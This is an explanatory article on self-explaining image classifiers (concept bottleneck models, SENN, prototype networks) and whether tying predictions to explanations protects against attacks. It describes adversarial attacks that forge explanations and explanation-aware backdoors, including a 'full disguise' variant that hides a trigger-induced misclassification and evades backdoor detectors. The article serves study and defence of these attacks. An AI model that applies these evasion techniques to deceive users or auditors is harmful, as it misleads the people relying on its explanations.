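# Self-explaining models: what tying a prediction to its explanation does for security

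## Self-explaining models and explanations added afterwards

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model that computes its prediction from an explanation it produces itself. The explanation may be a list of named concepts ("black wing", "bone spur") with a score for each, or a list of similarities between the input and stored examples. Most explanations of neural networks are instead post-hoc, meaning that the network is trained for accuracy alone and a separate method then identifies which parts of an input mattered to the result.

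The difference matters for security because a self-explaining model's prediction and explanation share computation and parameters, so a disturbance to one can disturb the other. Some researchers expect this coupling to protect the explanation from tampering, others think it gives users a false sense of security, and still others think it only moves the weak point to a different part of the model.

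### One classifier, two explanations

An image classifier might grade knee x-rays by the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who wants to know why a patient received the worst grade can request a saliency map, which colours each pixel of the x-ray by how much the score for that grade would change if the pixel changed slightly. The map may highlight the gap between the bones. It is computed after the classifier has assigned the grade, so deleting the map doesn't change the grade.

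Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a different kind of grader in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its first part scores ten clinical concepts, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. Its second part computes the grade from those ten scores only. A radiologist can read the scores and also change the grade by editing them, which she couldn't do with a saliency map. If the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the scan, she can overwrite that score and the second part computes a new grade.

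Post-hoc methods differ in how much of the model's inner workings they use. Some follow the model's gradients backwards from the output to the pixels. Others only query the model and fit a simpler one to its outputs around a single input. Still others search the hidden layers of a finished network for human concepts, which can work only if the network happens to have learnt them. When Koh and colleagues tried this on bird photographs, linear readouts from an ordinary network's hidden layer got 9.3% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for models trained on the concepts from the start.

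The designers of self-explaining models also object to post-hoc methods more generally. Li, Liu and colleagues argued in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) that a separate explanation method brings its own assumptions, so one can easily produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of the same classification, none of them the real reason. They instead made the explanation part of the calculation, which removes the need to guess how the model carried out the last step. The earlier steps, from pixels to concepts, still happen inside an ordinary deep network, and people still use post-hoc methods to examine them. For example, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency maps to a concept-based model.

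### An encoder and a prediction head

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, wrote several of these designs in one notation, and a slightly simpler version of it will do here. Every self-explaining model has an encoder, which turns the input into concept scores or similarities, and a prediction head, which turns those into a prediction. The encoder is a large neural network. The head is usually a weighted sum that a patient person could check with a calculator. (The original papers use the letters f, g and h for different parts, so the same letter can mean the encoder in one formula and the whole model in another.)

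The self-explaining neural network, or SENN, of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, starts from linear regression. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, so anyone can read off what each feature contributed. SENN keeps the sum and changes its ingredients. A small number k of learned concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) replaces the raw features, and relevance scores θ₁(x), …, θₖ(x), which a second neural network computes afresh for each input, replace the fixed coefficients:

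f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation is by definition the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)), where the value hᵢ(x) is how strongly a concept is present and the relevance θᵢ(x) is how much it counts. A concept with value 0.8 and relevance 2.5 adds 2 to the score. With several classes, each concept has a separate relevance for each class.

SENN fits the scheme with one complication. The head only multiplies and adds, but its weights, θ, also come from the input, through a deep network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conceded that with no restriction on θ the model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network, so they added a stability condition, a training penalty that discourages θ from changing quickly between similar inputs.

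Nobody names SENN's concepts in advance, so the user has to work out what each one means. The model learns them with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. The user sees a numbered list of concepts with their relevance scores and, beside each concept, a small grid of the training images that activate it most. In the SENN paper's example with handwritten digits, one concept's grid consisted mostly of sevens and seemed to stand for diagonal strokes. That concept counted strongly towards the predictions for two different digits that both contained such a stroke.

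A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, is built from the start around concepts that people have named and labelled in the training data. It has the form f(g(x)), where the encoder g predicts the concepts from the input and the head f predicts the class from the concepts. The prediction therefore relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck", as Koh and colleagues put it. Their bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to tell 200 species apart, and its head was a single linear layer. The head of their knee model was a small three-layer network, which is harder to read. A user sees the concept names with their scores and can change any score to see how the prediction changes.

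The original attribute labels in the bird data were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". The labels therefore describe the species, and an individual photograph may not match them.

There are three ways to train a CBM. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the head separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training also fits the encoder first, but then trains the head on the encoder's concept predictions, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the class error plus λ times the concept error, so λ sets how much the concept error counts. When λ is zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows without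 limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

With joint training, the class labels influence what the encoder puts into each concept score. This improved accuracy on the birds, where the joint model (λ = 0.01) misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knees, joint and sequential training were equally accurate, and both slightly beat the ordinary network. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, in which independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but doesn't train the head on the noisy concept scores it receives in use. Sequential training fixes that mismatch and still prevents the class labels from influencing the encoder.

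Prototype networks don't need concept labels and classify an image by its resemblance to learned prototypes. The network of Li and colleagues compresses the whole image with an autoencoder and measures the squared distance from the result to each prototype (there are 15 for handwritten digits). The head then takes a weighted sum of the distances for each class. Because the prototypes are in the same compressed space as the images, the autoencoder's decoder can turn them into images, and the person sees a row of typical digits with a distance under each. The network reached 99.22% accuracy on the standard digit test, nearly matching the 99.23% of a comparable ordinary network.

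*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses prototypes of image parts instead of whole images. Its model, ProtoPNet, divides the encoder's output into a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph. For every prototype, it finds the nearest cell, at distance d, and computes the similarity log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is large when d is small. The classification head weights these similarities and adds them up for each class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the person sees a list of matched parts, such as a box around the bird's head beside a prototypical woodpecker head, with similarity 6.499, and a box around its wing beside a prototypical wing, with similarity 4.392.

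ProtoPNet's training has three stages. First, the encoder and the prototypes are trained together while the head's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and other classes. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class. Finally, the head is trained alone, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero. Projection justifies showing a real photograph for each prototype. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, criticised later designs that left it out, arguing that an unprojected prototype is an arbitrary vector and its nearest training patch may be very far away.

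ProtoViT keeps projection but replaces the encoder with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Each prototype consists of several sub-parts. A matching procedure pairs each sub-part with a different patch, starting with the most similar pair, and requires the chosen patches to lie near one another. The prototype's score is the sum of the pairs' similarities. The person sees a cluster of small boxes that can follow the shape of a beak or a wing, instead of the single rectangle that ProtoPNet draws.

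*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) stores no prototype vectors. At each place in the image, the encoder divides a total of 1 among all prototypes, which pushes each patch toward a single prototype. A prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is the highest value it reaches anywhere in the image. The head multiplies presence scores by weights that are never negative and mostly zero. If two relevant prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 5 and 3, the class scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.9. An image that contains nothing relevant scores close to zero for every class, so the model can abstain. The prototypes are first trained without class labels to respond the same way to two altered copies of the same patch, and then the whole model is trained together.

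*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-based prototype networks, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the head is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the architecture, but the third depends on what the encoder has learnt, which the architecture does not show.

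In all these designs, a person usually sees less than the head uses. The full explanation consists of every concept value, similarity and weight that enters the head. The displayed explanation is the part or summary shown on screen. With 10 prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's full explanation has 2,000 similarities, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that every prototype slightly influences every class in its dense head. PIP-Net comes much closer to showing everything, since the prototypes with non-zero weight for a class give that class's exact score. But according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), the user sees image regions only for prototypes whose weight exceeds a threshold. The boxes that mark image regions are also summaries. To picture a prototype, ProtoPNet draws the smallest rectangle around the most strongly activated 5% of pixels.

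### What it means for an explanation to be tied to a prediction

People who say that a model ties its explanation to its prediction can mean three separate things.

They may mean that the model computes its prediction from the explanation alone. Two inputs with the same full explanation must then get the same prediction. All the designs above have this property, as described in their papers. A model that also feeds the raw input to its head lacks it, because the input can then affect the prediction without passing through the concepts.

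Or they may mean that the explanation and the prediction use the same encoder parameters, so that retraining the encoder for one also changes the other. This is true whenever the explanation lies on the path to the prediction, but it can also be true when the explanation is off that path. Koh and colleagues describe a multi-task model in which one encoder feeds two separate outputs, the concepts and the class. Changing the encoder affects both, but editing a concept score does not change the class. Even a gradient-based saliency map is tied to the prediction in this sense, because it is computed from the classifier's parameters. Shared parameters alone therefore do not distinguish self-explaining models from post-hoc explanation.

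The remaining meaning concerns training, which minimises a single joint loss covering both the prediction and the quality of the explanation. SENN's loss is the sum of the classification error, the stability penalty and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Li and colleagues minimise four terms together, which favour accuracy, faithful reconstruction, prototypes close to training images and training images close to prototypes. A joint loss is optional in a CBM, which can also be trained sequentially. The explanation then still lies fully on the path from input to prediction, although the class labels are not used to train the encoder.

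| Design | Explanation on the path | Same encoder parameters | One joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | yes | yes | yes |
| Prototype network of Li and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| ProtoPNet, ProtoViT | yes | yes | for encoder and prototypes; the head learns last, alone |
| PIP-Net | yes | yes | yes, after pretraining without class labels |
| CBM, joint training | yes | yes | yes |
| CBM, independent or sequential training | yes | yes | no |
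| Multi-task model with concepts | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient saliency map on an ordinary classifier | no | yes | no |

An argument that relies on one of these properties may fail for a model that has only the others. For instance, the claim that class labels distort the concepts applies to a jointly trained CBM but much less to a sequential one.

### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker may control

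One of the two kinds of attack that recur in experiments on these models is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, chosen to make a model misbehave. The attacker looks for a changed version of an input x, x* = x + Δx, that keeps the change within a budget, ‖Δx‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = ∞, no single pixel may change by more than ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs.

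A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. On images without the trigger, the model can work as well as one with no backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test may not expose the backdoor.

When a model outputs only a class, an attacker usually tries to make that class wrong. If the model also outputs an explanation, the attacker can target that too.

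An attacker may want to change the explanation without changing the prediction. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, define this case as an input x* that stays within the budget and satisfies f(x*) = f(x), but whose explanation differs from that of x. A doctor might then receive the right diagnosis with reasons that lead her to reject it or to treat the wrong thing. The attacker may also want to spoil explanations in general. Baniecki and Biecek consider an adversary who replaces a model's prototypes with uninformative ones.

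The opposite aim, which Baniecki and Biecek call disguising, is to change the prediction while the person still sees the original explanation. If the model computes its prediction only from the explanation, the full explanation cannot stay identical while the prediction changes. The attacker has to change the full explanation in ways that the displayed version doesn't show.

An attacker may also change both the prediction and the explanation so that they agree, giving a false prediction a plausible false reason. Baniecki and Biecek call this a red herring. In their example, an attack switches a skin-lesion classifier's answer from benign to malignant and alters the explanation to hide why. A check for consistency between the explanation and the prediction would not detect the attack.

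An attacker's access matters as much as their goal. An attacker who controls only the input can change the encoder's output for one image at a time, but not the parameters. One who can alter the training data can influence the parameters, for instance by adding images that carry a trigger and a false label. In a network that projects its prototypes, the pictures that users later see also come from the training images. An attacker who controls the model can do the most, because they can retrain the encoder, rewrite the head's weights or swap the stored prototypes directly.

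Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's workings in full, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and observe the answers. Even a white-box attacker may be able to change only the input. Baniecki and Biecek assume full access to the data and the model. This strong assumption suits a test of how badly a design can fail, but how realistic it is depends on where the model comes from. A hospital that trains a classifier on its own x-rays mainly has to worry about altered inputs, while one that downloads a finished model must also trust whoever trained it.

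## The case that coupling protects explanations

Researchers who favour coupling start from the complaint that a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong without anyone noticing. Rudin (2018) gave the best-known version of this complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, who co-wrote both ProtoPNet and the prototype network of Li and colleagues, is mainly concerned with faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model computes. Security researchers later found that the same separation helps attackers.

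### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. The usual way to explain one is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so the explanation has to be wrong for some inputs. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, a judge or doctor looking at one case can't tell whether it belongs to the 10% where the explanation is wrong.

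Even an imitation that produces the right outputs may compute them differently from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can rely on race even if the original does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

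This argument doesn't cover saliency maps, because they don't imitate the network. A gradient map, for example, correctly gives the gradient. Rudin objects that such maps leave out too much, because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. She prints two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

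Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. One example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, it is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The rules are both the model and the explanation, so an attacker has no separate explanation to tamper with.

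Rudin doubts the claim, sometimes made by owners of secret models, that secrecy stops people from gaming them. She argues that if people can game a score once they know how it works, it was probably a poor measure to begin with. Raising a well-designed credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. Her argument fits scores built from facts about a person's life better than it fits image classifiers, where an attacker can change pixels without changing what the picture shows.

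Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data. That evidence comes from tables of meaningful features. Results for images are more mixed, as Koh and colleagues found with their bird and knee models. Deep self-explaining models also have only part of the three-rule list's advantage, because a person can read the head but not the encoder.

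### How attackers change a post-hoc explanation alone

A model makes a prediction f(x), and a post-hoc method produces an explanation e(x) of that prediction. Both depend on the model and the input, but the model never uses e(x) to compute f(x). Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) explain in *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on post-hoc explanations, that an adversary can exploit any gap between the two. The simplest attack perturbs the input to change e(x) without changing f(x). In an image, the attacker can adjust thousands of pixels, and keeping one class label fixed restricts those adjustments very little.

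Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) with the first attack of this kind. The attacker changes the image in small steps, each time computing which direction of change in the pixels would alter the explanation most and moving every pixel a fixed amount that way. The total change to any pixel must stay below a limit, and the predicted class must stay the same. The resulting image looks the same to a person but can have a drastically different saliency map.

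Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also chose what the new map would show. In one example, the altered image kept its class, but its heat map showed the words "This explanation is manipulated" (retold by Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026, in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*).

Heo and colleagues (2019) left the images unchanged and adjusted the model's parameters until the explanations for two classes swapped places, or until the explanations no longer resembled the original ones. Accuracy stayed high in both cases.

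Slack and colleagues (2020) attacked LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain a prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input. Many of those copies look unlike real data, so the researchers could build a classifier that detected them. The classifier discriminated by race when classifying real people but used a harmless feature on the copies, so the explanation pointed to the harmless feature.

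Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, combined a false prediction with a false explanation. They took a well-trained network and trained it further on ordinary images mixed with images that carried a trigger. Every image came with a target label and a target explanation, and the training loss was

(1 − λ) × classification error + λ × distance between the explanation and its target.

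For ordinary images, the target was the original network's own explanation, so nothing should look unusual until the trigger appears. For images with the trigger, the attacker could choose. One version kept the correct class and displayed an arbitrary pattern. Another was a red herring, with a false class and a misleading explanation. A version they called full disguise changed the class and still gave the explanation that the original network would have given for the image without the trigger. (Training on explanations requires second derivatives, which are zero for the standard activation function, ReLU. They therefore trained with a smooth substitute and put ReLU back afterwards.)

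These backdoors worked against three families of explanation method: gradients, class-activation maps and methods that pass relevance backwards through the layers. They also got past SentiNet and Februus, two defences that use explanations to find backdoor triggers. In a test on Android malware, the trigger made the classifier label a malicious program as benign, and the explanation highlighted the program's benign features.

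The network can be at fault as well as the explanation method. Baniecki and Biecek attribute the success of the Ghorbani attack to the network, which is itself easy to disturb. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found something similar in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), a companion paper to their SENN work. They applied LIME and SHAP to two classifiers trained on the same two-dimensional data. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied sharply between neighbouring points for a two-layer neural network. A self-explaining model built on an equally unstable network could have the same problem, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a constraint on how the network behaves.

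### How well post-hoc explanations can be defended

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger wrote that defences against these attacks were scarce compared with defences for predictions. They considered the most pressing open question to be what robustness guarantees a post-hoc method could have. They also found that researchers used the same words for different kinds of robustness, and that some of these kinds could conflict. For example, a defence that keeps the explanation the same whenever the input changes slightly will stop the Ghorbani attack, but it will also keep the explanation the same when an attacker has changed the prediction.

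Some guarantees did exist. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and for a variant of LIME. When the input moves by some distance, the explanation moves by at most G/(2σ) times that distance, where G is the largest gradient of the model and σ is the size of the noise, so doubling the noise halves the bound. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives a bound for SHAP. If a model's output usually changes by at most L times the change in the input, then SHAP explanations usually change by at most 2 · d^(1/p) · L times that change, where d is the number of features and p is the norm that measures distance. With 100 features and ordinary Euclidean distance (p = 2), the factor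 is 20L. Both results limit how far an attacker can change an explanation, but they depend on the model being smooth and don't show that the explanation is true.

Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether adversarial training, the standard defence for predictions, also protects explanations. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and add the altered images to the training data with the correct labels. The study used small colour photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), a 20-layer network and Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer. The attacker knew each defended model in full, retuned the attack for it, and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. One attack was meant to make the heat map show a square without changing the predicted class. Seven people judged sample maps to set how closely a map had to match the square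 for the attack to count as a success.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Heat maps forged, class unchanged | Accuracy when the attacker changes the class and keeps the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 35.0% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 31.2% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 38.0% |
| ATEX, designed for explanations | 87.8% | 30.8% | 2.6% |
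| CRC, designed for explanations | 77.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% |

PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART don't use explanations during training, yet they stopped nearly every forgery. Hahnemann and colleagues don't know why. They also built versions that trained on attacks against explanations, which took up to six times as much compute, and most of these did worse. The exception, based on TRADES, kept 88.1% accuracy and allowed only 0.2% of forgeries under the exact attack it was trained on. But it classified only 2.9% of images correctly when the attacker instead changed the class and kept the heat map.

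So post-hoc explanations can sometimes be defended. In this experiment, ordinary adversarial training prevented forged heat maps but lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 points. The experiment covered one small dataset, one network design and one explanation method, though Hahnemann and colleagues expect the result to generalise. The last column still supports a strong case for coupling. With the best ordinary defence, the network got 62% of images wrong under attack, compared with about a quarter without an attack, and the attacker kept the heat maps close to their originals.

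### The guarantee that coupling gives

A self-explaining model rules out a perfect version of that attack. Let E(x) be the full explanation of an input x, and let c be the rule by which the head turns an explanation into a prediction, so that f(x) = c(E(x)). Then:

1. If E(x) = E(x*), then c(E(x)) = c(E(x*)), so f(x) = f(x*).
2. Therefore, if f(x) ≠ f(x*), then E(x) ≠ E(x*).

In a self-explaining model, an attacker who changes the prediction must also change the full explanation. This holds for any input, any size of perturbation and any encoder, however complicated or fragile. No post-hoc method offers that guarantee, and the full-disguise backdoor shows how closely an attacker can preserve the old explanation when nothing ties it to the prediction. Anyone who records a self-explaining model's full explanations has a record of every changed prediction, but they still have to notice the change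 and recognise it as suspicious.

The full explanation, E(x), includes the head's weights as well as the concept scores. Otherwise, an attacker with access to the model could rewrite the weights and change the prediction while the explanation stayed the same. With the weights included, that tampering also changes the explanation. However, the guarantee fails for models with a second route from input to prediction.

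Coupling guarantees that the explanation changes whenever the prediction does, but the explanation can also change while the prediction stays the same. Suppose a SENN has two concepts. For one image, their values are 0.8 and 0.5 and their relevances are 2.5 and 2, so the score is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. For another image, the relevances are the same but the values are 0.4 and 1, so the score is 0.4 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 3. The first concept contributes more to the score for the first image, and the second concept contributes more for the second. This can happen because an explanation with k concepts has 2k numbers, and fixing the score constrains them with only one equation.

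The two-concept example shows that a manipulated explanation need not lead to the wrong outcome, but people sometimes state the argument the wrong way round and assume that it must. Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025), in *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint by three Harvard students, write that manipulating the explanation in a model of this kind would lead to the wrong outcome, which makes it harder for a third party to profit from the change. They also warn, soundly, that the model has no particular advantage over a post-hoc method if a change too small for people to see can alter both the explanation and the outcome.

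The two-line proof doesn't establish how much the explanation must change, and the amount could be tiny. For a head with fixed weights, a short calculation gives a minimum. Suppose class A leads class B by m, and let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If the concept values change by Δh, the lead changes by wᵀΔh, whose size is at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δh‖. So B can't overtake A until ‖Δh‖ reaches m/‖w‖. With a lead of 3 and ‖w‖ = 1.5, the concept values have to move by at least 2, which someone may well notice. With a lead of 0.03 and the same ‖w‖, a movement of 0.02 can be enough.

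This calculation doesn't apply directly to SENN, because SENN's weights θ also depend on the input. An attacker might change the prediction through θ while barely changing the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stability condition limits this.

### SENN's stability condition

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that any explanation should be explicit, so that people can understand it immediately; faithful, so that the features it marks as important really are important; and stable, so that similar inputs get similar explanations.

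SENN's additive form helps make its explanations faithful. A common test of faithfulness is to remove a feature and measure how far the predicted probability falls. With an ordinary image network, a tester has to paint over pixels, which creates an unnatural picture. With SENN, setting θᵢ to zero removes concept i from the sum exactly, and the score falls by θᵢhᵢ, the contribution listed for that concept in the explanation.

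Stability needs an extra rule. For every input x₀, there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < δ.

The relevance scores can change by at most L times the change in the concept values. If L = 2 and the concept values change by 0.1, the relevance scores can change by at most 0.2. The limit is based on the change in concepts rather than pixels because the model is supposed to act as a linear model of its concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the rule local because real data often has an irregular shape, and a single L for all inputs might be too strict.

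This strengthens the guarantee near x₀. If a nearby input has the same concept values as x₀, the right-hand side is zero, so its relevance scores, and therefore its prediction, must also be the same. An attacker making a small enough change to the input has to change at least one concept value to alter the prediction. But the condition doesn't limit how large L can be. With L = 1,000, a barely visible change in the concepts could come with a complete rearrangement of the relevance scores.

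Training can't check the condition at every point, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a penalty as a stand-in. If θ were constant, the gradient of the prediction would be θᵀJₕ, where Jₕ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. They therefore penalise the difference between this and the real gradient:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

By the product rule, the gradient of f = Σθᵢhᵢ is Σθᵢ∇hᵢ + Σhᵢ∇θᵢ. Subtracting the first sum leaves the penalised term, Σhᵢ∇θᵢ, which is the change in the relevance scores weighted by the concept values. Driving this term to zero usually makes θ steadier, but it doesn't enforce the full condition. Its parts can cancel when one relevance score rises as another falls, and a concept whose value is zero adds nothing however fast its relevance changes. A factor λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to classification error.

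### The 2018 stability experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first showed the problem on an ordinary digit classifier. They added faint random noise to an image, which changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001. The post-hoc explanations changed considerably, although nobody had designed the noise to disturb them.

Their main test searched for the worst case. Around each input, they looked for the neighbour that made this ratio largest:

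change in the explanation ÷ change in the concepts

A low maximum means a stable explanation. For post-hoc methods, the denominator is the change in the raw input. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods tested. On the COMPAS and breast-cancer data, its stability also improved as λ increased. In one COMPAS example, two people's records differed only in the entry for whether the person was African American. The model trained with the penalty gave consistent explanations for the two, while the one trained without it was less stable.

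The penalty did little harm to accuracy. On handwritten digits, SENN scored 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one tested. It scored 82.02% on COMPAS, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, and 78.56% on CIFAR-10, which the SENN paper describes as typical for a model of its size. A moderate penalty often improved accuracy slightly, probably because it discouraged overfitting. These models are small by current standards, and the CIFAR-10 score is well below the 91.9% that the undefended network reached in Hahnemann and colleagues' Karlsruhe study.

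The search tested SENN more severely than the other methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow SENN's gradients directly to its worst neighbour. For the other methods they had to search by trial, with 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the rest, so they may have missed even worse cases for those methods.

The choice of ratio is a more serious problem. On COMPAS and other tabular data, SENN used the raw features as its concepts, so the comparison was fair because every method had the same denominator. When SENN learns its concepts, as it does for images, its ratio divides by the change in those concepts, while the ratio for post-hoc methods divides by the change in pixels. SENN's numerator also includes only the relevance scores, θ. If a small change to an image changes the concept values a lot but not the relevance scores, SENN counts as perfectly stable. Zheng and colleagues exploited this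 gap a year later.

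## The case that coupling gives false security, and the view that it moves the weak point

Sceptics think most arguments for coupling have the same gap as SENN's stability score, which divides by the change in the concept values but doesn't limit that change. Coupling guarantees that the full explanation changes whenever the prediction does. But the explanation comes from an encoder, an ordinary neural network, so the sceptics expect whatever works against such networks to work against the explanation too. They add that calling the model "interpretable" makes people less careful. Other researchers think an explanation layer makes a model less sensitive to some changes and more sensitive to others.

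### An ordinary network computes the explanation

Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to SENN's stability condition, which constrains the relevance scores θ but not the concept values h. An encoder that is too sensitive to small input changes even scores better, because stability is measured as the change in θ divided by the change in h, and lower is better. Suppose a small change to an image moves the relevance scores by 0.2. If the concept values move by 0.1, the ratio is 2. If they move by 1, the ratio is only 0.2, although the explanation has changed far more.

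The prototype network of Li and colleagues is the extreme case. Its head has fixed weights, so θ never changes and SENN's stability ratio is zero for every input, the most stable result possible. Zheng and colleagues could still drastically change an input's distances to the prototypes without changing the predicted class. They suggested making the encoder more stable, either by training it on attacked images or by adding a second stability condition that limits how much h changes relative to the input.

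Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, gave the argument a theoretical basis. In their kind of concept bottleneck model, the encoder estimates the probability of each combination of attributes, such as "red, circle, slash" for a no-entry sign. The head stores the probability of each class given each combination and takes a weighted average:

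P(class | image) = Σ P(attributes | image) × P(class | attributes), summed over all combinations.

Chen and Zhao proved that an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than it shifts the attribute probabilities, because averaging can't amplify a change. If the attribute probabilities shift by at most 0.05, so do the class probabilities. A linear head can amplify a change. With a weight of 10, a change of 0.05 in one concept moves the score by 0.5. Chen and Zhao conclude that the robustness of the whole model depends solely on the encoder, which they call a black box. Their theorem does show that a robust encoder ensures a robust prediction, but it sets only an upper limit. The prediction can be robust even when the encoder is fragile, since many attribute combinations can lead to the same class.

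Sceptics of prototype networks object that a network's measure of similarity may not match a person's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network rates two image patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found cases where the network matched patches that look nothing alike to a person, which makes the explanation absurd. They also found cases where it treated two patches very differently although a person can't tell them apart, so the prediction depends on something the person can't see in the explanation. They called for caution but accepted that prototypes are often useful. They noted that anyone can spot a silly match in bird images, but even a bad match may look reasonable in a medical scan.

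### Why an explanation might lower the reader's guard

A self-explaining model may be as easy to fool as an ordinary one, but it gives false security only if people also trust it more because it explains itself. Baniecki and Biecek think people do, and they attribute this to visual confirmation bias. Someone who sees two image patches side by side, with a high similarity score between them, looks for a resemblance and usually finds one. They think prototypes, like post-hoc explanations, are useful for examining a network but give no better guarantee that the model is correct.

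The sceptics are right that coupling doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. It guarantees only that the prediction follows from the full explanation, and a wrong prediction can follow from a wrong explanation. Post-hoc methods don't guarantee even that consistency, so the sceptics' argument is no reason to prefer them.

Baniecki and Biecek are less worried about CBMs. An attacker can't replace labelled concepts with pictures of something else, as happened with prototypes, and a reader can compare a score for "bone spur" with the x-ray. Any shortcut the model learns at least has a name. They knew of no backdoor attacks on CBMs when they wrote, so their judgement about the design was untested.

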